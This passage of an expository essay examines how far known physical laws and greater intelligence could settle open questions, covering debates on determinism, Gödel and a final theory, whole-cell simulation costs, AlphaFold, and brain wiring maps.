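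We often don't know which kind of difficulty we face. In Edge's *Plectics*, Gell-Mann says nobody knows whether Earth's biochemistry is nearly the only kind possible or one of many. A mind that could simulate chemistry well enough might settle this by using the laws we already have to test alternatives.

### Ellis and Rovelli on the brain

The cosmologist George Ellis thinks that microphysics, meaning the particles and their laws, doesn't determine what a brain does, while the physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks it does. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis, 2020) includes an edited version of their exchange, in which both accept that the laws never change for living things, that nobody could do the calculations, and that we need ideas like "smoking" and "cancer" to understand the world.

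Rovelli holds that the complete state of the particles at one time fixes the probability of everything that happens later. He regards higher-level causes as a convenient way to talk about particles. When we say that Jupiter slightly raised the tide at Marseille, "Jupiter" is short for an enormous number of grains of matter, each pulling on the water. In the same way, "smoking" stands for a vast set of arrangements of particles, many of which develop into arrangements we call cancer.

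Rovelli gives Ellis the test case of two imaginary planets where people play chess with slightly different rules for castling. The rules are far removed from physics, yet they change how the games go. But the players must remember different rules, so their brains must differ physically. Rovelli says that no difference at a high level can exist without a difference among the particles.

Ellis accepts this for any single moment but not over time. He argues that a brain is an open system that constantly takes in new information, and that learning changes the connections that guide the next signal, so the brain's state this morning can't determine what its owner thinks tonight. Rovelli had already said he would include the surroundings as well as the brain.

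Ellis calls this "the whole universe gambit", and his main reply is that the universe isn't deterministic either. A high-energy photon can damage a gene, and which gene it hits is random. A random mutation in a virus can start a pandemic, which then changes what millions of people think about. Ellis insists that science has to explain individual events and not just their odds, including why Rovelli's emails contained the words they did.

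Chance stops microphysics from fixing a single future, but Rovelli claimed only that microphysics fixes the probabilities. Ellis's higher-level causes can't settle what chance leaves open. If a photon is equally likely to hit either of two genes, knowing all about biology, psychology and politics won't tell anyone which one it will hit. Biology could make a difference only by changing the odds that quantum mechanics gives, and Ellis agrees that biology doesn't change the laws. So Rovelli has the better argument on whether microphysics fixes everything that is fixed at all.

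Ellis is more convincing about explanation. Rovelli wrote about Jupiter because he wanted a vivid example, and a list of particle positions wouldn't include that reason. Ellis also claims that nobody could calculate the chance of cancer from the particles alone, even in principle, because "cancer" isn't a term in physics. Someone who knew which arrangements of particles count as cancer could do it, but a person who had only the equations might never think of grouping the arrangements that way.

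### What an ideal reasoner could work out

The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson asked in 2001 whether a reasoner with no limits on time or memory could supply those groupings for itself. They gave this reasoner four things to start with:

- every truth about the fundamental particles and laws;
- the assurance that nothing else exists beyond what the description requires;
- its own location in the world, since a complete map doesn't come with a "you are here" mark;
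- every truth about what conscious experiences are like.

They argued that the reasoner could then work out every ordinary truth by thought alone. For example, it could calculate that H<sub>2</sub>O molecules form a clear liquid that fills the lakes, falls as rain and boils in kettles. Anyone who understands the word "water" knows that it refers to whatever does these things around here, so the reasoner could conclude that water is H<sub>2</sub>O without further experiment.

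Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued two years earlier that understanding the word "water" isn't enough. In their view, scientists identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O partly because it is simpler to believe in one substance than in two that always occur together, and a preference for simplicity isn't part of what the word means. The disagreement is narrow, because Block and Stalnaker's scientist also ends up knowing that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, but has to appeal to simplicity to get there.

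The ideal reasoner is a poor guide to minds that could exist, because nothing made of matter has unlimited time and memory. Also, no computer can work out the spectral gap of every material, even when the law is known. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, an ideal reasoner could deduce the facts about lakes, cells and economies from the physical facts, but a real mind might still be unable to.

Their list includes conscious experience because Chalmers doubts that anyone could derive it from the rest of the list. In 1982 Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, there are facts beyond the physical ones she already knew.

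A complete physical account seems to explain water but not the experience of red, because of what the words mean. Once we know everything that H<sub>2</sub>O does, nothing about water remains to be explained. But someone could know everything that a person's brain does when she sees red, including why she says "how vivid", and still seem able to ask why the process feels like anything.

Some philosophers who think that everything is physical reply that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining red, rather than a fact. Others say that she learns a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, as someone might who discovers that her neighbour is a famous novelist. Jackson later gave up his conclusion that physics leaves something out.

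*Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* reports that Chalmers expects consciousness to be the only case of strong emergence in nature, meaning a property of a whole system with causal powers of its own. Such a property would require new physics. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* instead treats "strong emergence" as a temporary label for whatever scientists haven't explained yet. Rainbows, for example, seemed unrelated to any known law until scientists explained them.

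The rainbow isn't a close comparison, because explaining it meant explaining what light does, and Chalmers would agree that science can explain everything a brain does. But Carroll's argument raises a difficulty for Chalmers too. If consciousness changes how particles move, someone has to say which term in the equations is wrong. If it doesn't, our experiences have no effect on what we say about them, which is hard to believe. Chalmers might be right that a final theory of physics would need extra laws connecting brains to experiences. Those laws would extend the theory to cover experience, but they wouldn't change its predictions about behaviour unless they also changed the physics.

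### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a final theory?

In 1979 Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century. By 2002 he had changed his mind, citing Gödel's theorem as one reason. He argued that if a physical theory is a mathematical model, and mathematics contains statements that nobody can prove, then there should be physical questions that nobody can answer with the theory.

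Hawking's example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can put it in physical terms by asking whether an even number of wooden blocks can always be divided into two piles, neither of which will form a rectangle more than one block wide. Hawking admits that this isn't the sort of unpredictability he means, because anyone with a particular set of blocks can find out whether it can be divided this way by trying every division.

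Hawking relies more on the fact that physicists and their models are part of the universe they describe. Storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place makes a black hole, so there is a limit to how detailed any model inside the universe can be. This reminds Hawking of the self-referring statement in Gödel's proof, and he concludes that the search for laws will probably never end. He says he is glad, because physicists would otherwise stagnate.

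His argument limits how much a model can record about the state of the world, but the laws might still be short. The rules of the Game of Life fit in one sentence, although no finite list of axioms can settle every question about what its patterns will do. Gödel's theorem is about what follows from a set of rules, so it doesn't show that the rules themselves are incomplete or that nobody can find them.

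Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. Their argument has four steps.

1. A final theory that a computer could work with would be a finite list of axioms, with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions.
2. It would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem there would be true statements it couldn't prove.
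3. Some of these statements would be about physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. So no algorithm can capture all of physics. A complete theory must include a non-algorithmic source of truth, and no computer could simulate the universe.

Their third step has little support. The theorems they cite about undecidable properties of materials concern infinite systems or general methods, and none shows that the state of a particular black hole is unprovable.

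The fourth step doesn't follow even if we grant the third. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, points out that a computer can carry out a set of rules without being able to prove everything about them. No program can determine for every pattern in the Game of Life whether it will eventually settle down, but a phone can run any finite pattern one step at a time, because computing the next step doesn't require that answer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) made the same objection. To show that no computer could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that depends on the solution to an undecidable problem at each step, and Redden notes that nobody has found one.

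They also misstate a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed that a theory can't prove of any particular string that its Kolmogorov complexity is above a certain limit. In their version, a theory can't decide any statement whose own complexity is above the limit. But the statement that a random string of a trillion digits equals itself is as complex as the string, and any theory of arithmetic can prove it.

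They appeal to Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems to explain how people could know truths that no algorithm can derive. That argument wrongly assumes that people can always tell whether a set of axioms is consistent.

Kiefer thinks physicists could never tell that a theory was final unless space and time come in smallest pieces and the world is finite. Otherwise, he argues, the theory would rest on a mathematical continuum about which some questions are undecidable. A simpler obstacle is that something new might appear at an energy nobody has tested, however well the theory fits the evidence. Physicists could therefore have the final theory without being certain of it.

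### Where unification stands

In late 2026 physicists still have no final theory. Maxwell unified electricity, magnetism and light in the nineteenth century, and Weinberg and others combined electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force in the 1960s. Nobody has joined the strong nuclear force to these two in a theory that experiments support. Gravity is even further from unification. Faizal and colleagues noted in September 2025 that there is no fully consistent quantum theory of gravity, only competing proposals such as string theory and loop quantum gravity.

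String theory has attracted the most hope. It needs supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, and Kiefer reports that the Large Hadron Collider has found no sign of any. No one has derived the Standard Model from string theory either. The theory also needs extra dimensions that curl up too small to see, and by one estimate they could do this in at least 10<sup>272,000</sup> ways. If each way gives different particles and forces, the ones we observe might be frozen accidents too. According to IAI's *Stephen Hawking's radical final theory*, Hawking came to a similar view late in his life, when he and the cosmologist Thomas Hertog proposed that the laws of physics themselves evolved.

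Testing these ideas directly is far beyond any collider. The Large Hadron Collider is a ring 27 kilometres around, and its collisions have about a thousand trillionth of the energy at which quantum gravity should become strong. With the same magnets, a ring that reached that higher energy would have to be about 2,500 light years around.

A more intelligent mind might not need such a machine. AI models have found proofs that mathematicians missed for decades, and the same kind of search may find a consistent theory of quantum gravity. Consistency alone wouldn't show that the theory described our universe, but physicists could check it against the fundamental constants. They have already measured some of these to ten digits, and today's theories can't explain any of the values. If a theory with no adjustable numbers gave the right values, few physicists would think it was a coincidence.

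## Why known laws have not settled biology or neuroscience

In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) built a bacterium with the smallest genome of any known cell that can grow in the laboratory, and nobody knew what 149 of its genes did. By 2022, according to JCVI, biologists had reduced the number of genes with unknown functions to 92, out of 493 in a slightly larger version called JCVI-syn3A. Those 92 were still unexplained even though biologists knew the cell's complete DNA sequence and physicists had known the laws that govern its atoms for about a century.

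People who know the laws may still lack the computing power to work out their consequences. They may also know too little about the particular system they are studying, or have all the facts but lack the concepts to make sense of them. Greater intelligence would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

### Simulating a cell atom by atom

An atom-by-atom simulation works out the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step can cover only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because the fastest bonds in a cell vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds.

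JCVI-syn3A is about 400 nanometres wide and takes 105 minutes to grow and divide. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the cell with just over six billion atoms, nearly half of them in the surrounding water. The table gives estimates of how long it would take to simulate one division.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Atoms | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
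| Femtoseconds in 105 minutes | 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Atom-steps | 3.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Operations per atom-step | 27,000 |
| Total operations | 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Time at 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second | 33 million years |

The 27,000 operations come from *AI-driven multiscale simulations illuminate mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 spike dynamics*, which gives operation counts for four simulations of the Covid virus and its parts. The smallest had 800,000 atoms and the largest 305 million, but all four needed between 27,000 and 29,000 operations per atom at each step. The number is high because the program has to calculate the forces between each atom and the roughly 700 others within 1.2 nanometres of it.

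The assumed speed is slightly below that of the supercomputer Frontier, which can do 1.19 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second according to *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing*. But simulations rarely come close to a computer's top speed. The largest virus simulation used less than 2 per cent of its supercomputer's peak. *New parallel computing algorithm of molecular dynamics* (Jung, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of 1.6 billion atoms on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer that ran at 8.3 nanoseconds a day. At that rate, simulating 105 minutes would take about two billion years, and the cell model has four times as many atoms.

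Adding more processors helps only up to a point, because each step depends on the one before. The fastest machines built for this purpose need about a microsecond per step, even for one small protein. If they could maintain that speed for a whole cell, simulating its division would still take 200,000 years. A computer ten centimetres wide that finished each step in the time light takes to cross it would need 67 years.

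Even a finished simulation wouldn't show a living cell. These programs treat atoms as balls that obey Newton's laws, with forces fitted partly to experiments, and the balls can't form new chemical bonds. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the reactions that keep the cell alive. A program that used quantum mechanics to model the electrons could include these reactions, but it would need many thousands of times more computation.

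Researchers would also need to know where everything in the cell starts. Stevens and colleagues used microscope images to position the cell's 503 ribosomes, but they placed about 60,000 proteins at random. Simulating an entire cell division might give the proteins time to move into realistic positions, but a short simulation can't, so its results depend on the guessed starting positions.

Stevens and colleagues replaced each small group of atoms with a single bead, which makes simulations about a thousand times faster, but their software still couldn't run the finished model. They expected to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future, which is at most about one sixty-millionth of a cell cycle. In *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues (2026) simulated one nanosecond of a version of the cell with half the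 diameter, equivalent to about a billion atoms.

### Simulating the same cell in less detail

Biologists can already simulate the whole cell cycle if they don't model individual atoms. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, divided the cell into a three-dimensional grid and tracked its proteins and RNA as they moved between boxes and reacted. They used ordinary rate equations for metabolism and a separate simulation for the chromosome. Each part of the model regularly updated the others, so when the cell ran short of the building blocks of DNA, for example, the chromosome copied itself more slowly.

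The team ran the simulation 50 times. Each run took four to six days on two graphics processors, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). The runs differed because molecules meet at random times. When the cell divides, each molecule is about equally likely to end up in either daughter cell. Of 100 copies of a protein, one daughter typically gets between 45 and 55.

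*Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reports that the simulated cells' average division time was within two minutes of the real cells' 105 minutes. The model also reproduced the number of ribosomes and how long RNA molecules last. This agreement is impressive, but the researchers had repeatedly refined the model against experiments and used images of real cells to constrain its growth. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction about something nobody had measured.

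An earlier model of the same cell did make such predictions. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that the model predicted the cell would divide sooner with genes for two extra enzymes, and experiments confirmed this. The model also implied that the cell needs an enzyme called a transaldolase to grow as fast as it does, yet none of the genes whose function is known seems to make one. Either the cell grows that fast without it, or one of the unexplained genes makes an unfamiliar version.

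The 2026 model has gaps too. Nobody knows how this cell separates the two copies of its chromosome, so the researchers added an artificial force that pushes them apart. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that the model also leaves out clusters of ribosomes working on the same RNA molecule, so it makes slightly too little of some large proteins.

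An accurate atomic simulation would separate the chromosomes even if nobody knew how cells do it, because the mechanism would follow from the forces between atoms. A coarser simulation includes only the mechanisms that its makers already know about or are willing to invent, such as the artificial force. It needs far less computation because biologists have spent decades working out what to leave out.

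### How AlphaFold avoids the physics

Stevens and colleagues needed the shapes of the cell's 452 different proteins. They got them from AlphaFold, which doesn't simulate how a protein folds. A protein starts as a chain of amino acids, and if each of 100 amino acids could sit in only three positions, the chain could take about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> shapes. The 2021 version of AlphaFold works roughly like this:

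1. It takes the protein's sequence of amino acids and searches databases for related proteins in other species.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one in some species, while in others both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch, because a mutation in one would have broken the protein unless the other changed to match.
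3. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises the entries until they fit together. If A is next to B and B is next to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. It places the amino acids in space, then feeds the result back through the network several times to improve it.

The network learned to do this from known structures. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public, its typical error along the backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom. Its accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, so it relies on the evolutionary record.

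A learned model can give the right answers without having learned the physics behind them. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how proteins bind other molecules. They took a protein with a pocket that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 still put the ATP in the pocket, though nothing was left to hold it there. It had apparently learned that proteins like this one bind ATP, as nearly all of them do in nature.

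A protein's shape also doesn't always reveal what the protein does. Biologists have predicted shapes for all the proteins in JCVI-syn3A, but still don't know the function of about a fifth of its genes.

### Can every natural pattern be learned?

In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis generalized from AlphaFold's success. He conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", one that runs on an ordinary computer. He argues that natural things have structure because some process selected them. Evolution selected proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and only planets with stable orbits remain. A learning algorithm can use that structure to avoid searching through every possibility.

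Proteins fit this explanation well. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that finding a protein chain's lowest-energy fold is NP-hard, even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. But that proof concerns the general problem of folding any possible chain. Cells need proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has kept chains that do, and AlphaFold only has to predict the folds of those.

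A theorem about quantum materials also supports Hassabis. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang, John Preskill and their collaborators proved that an ordinary computer can efficiently learn to predict the properties of a material with a spectral gap from data on other materials in the same phase. Under a widely accepted assumption, no efficient program can guarantee the same accuracy by calculating from the laws alone. So measurements can sometimes replace a calculation that would be too long for any mind.

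Codes are the hardest case for the conjecture. A computer, which is a physical object, can produce digits that are fully determined by a short secret key but look random to anyone without it. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that an algorithm able to learn certain simple kinds of rule from examples could also break standard codes. If secure codes exist, some patterns in the physical world can't be learned efficiently. Hassabis can exclude these patterns because nothing in nature selected them to be learnable, and he accepts that factoring large numbers may need brute force or a quantum computer. But then the conjecture covers only patterns with the right kind of structure, and we may not know which patterns have it until someone has learned them.

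Other hard cases involve details rather than patterns. Chaos limits how far ahead a learned model can forecast the weather, and no model can learn a historical accident that left no trace. The conjecture is more believable as a claim about what usually happens than about what will happen in a particular case.

The next large test is the cell. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) reports that AI models in biology still generally handle one task each, such as predicting a protein's shape. Eric Xing, a co-founder of GenBio AI, wants to connect models of DNA, proteins, cells and tissues into one simulator. He said in August that the company would soon release the first version.

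The main obstacle is a lack of data. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of known protein structures, but biologists have no comparable record of what happens inside cells when someone changes a gene or adds a drug. Dementia Researcher's *Virtual cells aim to turn raw data into predictive models of biology* predicts that better models will need ever larger and more varied data. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well several learned models could predict the effect of changing one or two genes on the activity of the others. None did better than very simple methods, such as adding up the separate effects of the two changes. More data may well improve these results, but collecting it will require new experiments.

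### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a diagram of the connections between them, traced by hand through thousands of electron microscope images. Forty years later nobody can simulate the worm's nervous system faithfully, although a laptop could easily run 302 simple model neurons.

The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or whether it makes the other more or less active. The worm has about 5,000 chemical synapses. If each could either excite or inhibit, the same diagram would allow about 10<sup>1,505</sup> combinations. Biologists can rule out most of them by identifying the chemicals each neuron releases and detects, but the connection strengths remain mostly unknown, and they change as the worm learns.

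Some signals don't follow the wiring diagram. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift through the body and affect distant neurons with the right receptors.

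A 2004 study suggests that even a very clever observer couldn't work out the missing numbers from the worm's behaviour. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different settings produced almost identical rhythms, so nobody who saw only the rhythm could tell which settings had produced it, however intelligent they were.

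A simulated worm can therefore move like a real one even if its model of the nervous system is wrong. In 2024 Chinese researchers released BAAIWorm, which connects 136 model neurons to a simulated body. It wriggles towards food much as a real worm does, but the researchers had adjusted the connections between its neurons to match recorded activity. A good test would be to damage the same neuron in the model and in a living worm and see whether their behaviour changes in the same way.

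### What the fly and mouse maps added

Wiring maps have become far larger since 1986, mainly because AI now does most of the tracing. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A 2025 map of a male fly also includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. The same year, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which is about a five-hundredth of the brain and contains some 84,000 neurons and 500 million synapses.

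The fly map has proved more informative than sceptics of wiring diagrams might have expected. In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues simulated the whole fly brain using the same crude rule for every neuron. They set each connection's strength by its number of synapses, and relied on an AI system's guess from the images to decide whether the connection excited or inhibited the next neuron. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of its predictions.

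Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and their colleagues went further in the same year by working out missing connection strengths without measuring them. They built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect movement in videos by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The strengths that worked best also made the model's neurons respond like real ones, in agreement with 26 earlier studies.

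This method is the best example so far of intelligence replacing measurement. It worked because biologists already knew that this part of the brain detects movement. Nobody can choose the right task for a circuit whose function is unknown.

The mouse project combined both kinds of data. Before researchers sliced up the tissue, they recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. A model they trained on the recorded activity can also predict how neurons respond to new kinds of images. But the map shows one mouse at one moment, and a different mouse would have different connections.

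### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked what neuroscientists would learn if they had no shortage of data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. Engineers know exactly how it works, and enthusiasts had already reconstructed every connection among its 3,510 transistors from photographs. They simulated the chip running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, recorded the state of every transistor throughout, and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

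| Method | What it found | Why it was little help |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some removals stopped only one of the games | The chip has no "Donkey Kong transistors". Each does a small general job that one game happened to need |
| Match each transistor's activity to the picture | Some switched more often at a particular screen brightness | They weren't there to represent brightness |
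| Average the activity over a region | Rhythms like those in recordings of brains | The rhythms didn't show what the region computed |
| Look for patterns shared by many transistors | Signals related to the chip's clock and its use of memory | The method couldn't identify what these signals were for |

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found "interesting structure in the data" but didn't explain how the chip processes information. An engineer would explain this with concepts such as a register, which holds a number, and an adder, which adds two numbers. None of the methods produced those concepts, although the data contained everything needed to form them.

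Critics reply that the test was unfair to neuroscience. A brain isn't much like a chip, since it has many kinds of cell and often keeps working when a few die. Neuroscientists also design experiments to test ideas. If they suspected that part of the chip did arithmetic, they could feed it pairs of numbers and check the output, but Jonas and Kording only watched it run three games. These are good reasons not to conclude that neuroscience is hopeless, but complete recordings, analysed with standard methods, still didn't lead to an explanation of the chip.

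Someone with the right concepts can work out what an unfamiliar chip does from its wiring alone. People who understand digital electronics have done this for many old chips. A far greater intelligence that had never seen a computer could probably invent the idea of an adder by looking for a short description of what the transistors do together.

### Does anyone need to understand the brain?

In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries argues that we can fully understand the brain only if there is a finite amount to know about it, we can get that knowledge, and we can understand what we get. If each condition has a 79 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is just under half.

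The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, which is doubtful, because a civilisation with much better instruments would probably also have better theories. The requirement that knowledge be finite is also too strict. Humphries takes it from Deutsch's argument that every good explanation raises a new question, but people could understand how the brain stores a memory without answering every question that follows.

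His argument about access is stronger. Suppose explaining behaviour required recording a large share of the brain's neurons at once while controlling many of them. Light is the best tool for this today, but the brain's tissue would scatter too much of the signal. More light would heat the neurons and change how they fire, and reaching the deeper parts would damage the tissue above them. Another technique might avoid these problems, but someone would have to invent it and show that it didn't alter the brain's activity.

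Humphries thinks medicine may not need a full explanation of the brain. If doctors could predict how a treatment changes a brain's activity, and how that activity changes behaviour, they could treat brain disorders without understanding why the predictions work. AlphaFold shows that prediction can come before understanding. But AlphaFold 3 failed on a protein unlike those found in nature, and a brain model might likewise fail on a diseased brain under a new treatment, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

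### What greater intelligence could replace

Suppose all experiments stopped today and an intelligence far greater than ours had every measurement people have ever made. The table gives a rough guess at what that intelligence could work out.

| Unsolved problem | What people mainly lack | Could it manage without new measurements? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a chip from complete recordings | Concepts | Yes |
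| Finding out what the minimal cell's unexplained genes do | Computation | Probably, for many of them |
| Predicting how a human cell responds to a new drug | Computation and facts about the cell | Partly |
| Simulating the worm's nervous system faithfully | Facts about its neurons | Probably not |
| Reconstructing a particular person's memories | Facts about that person's brain | No |

A better mind would start on the unexplained genes with their exact sequences, the laws of chemistry and the genomes of thousands of other species. It couldn't simulate the cell atom by atom on today's computers, but it might not have to. Human biologists have already cut a calculation from millions of years to six days by working out which details they could omit, and a better mind could probably find shortcuts they have missed.

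With better reasoning, scientists would need fewer measurements of the worm and the human brain, but they would still need some. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied artificial networks for which they had the complete wiring but not the properties of the individual neurons. They could often predict little about a network's behavior from the wiring alone. Once they added recordings from a small fraction of the neurons, they could often predict the activity of the rest. Their theory also helps researchers choose which neurons to record. If real brains are similar, a more intelligent scientist could learn as much from a few hundred well-chosen recordings as others would from many thousands.

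Genewein and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond the human level might not be able to cure ageing or upload human brains. Ageing follows similar patterns in billions of people, so researchers can combine evidence from many patients. But to upload a brain, someone would have to measure that particular brain, probably including the strength of its synapses. If a woman's memory is the only record of her first dog's name, no one can work out the name from the laws of physics or from other people's brains, and it is lost once that part of her brain decays.
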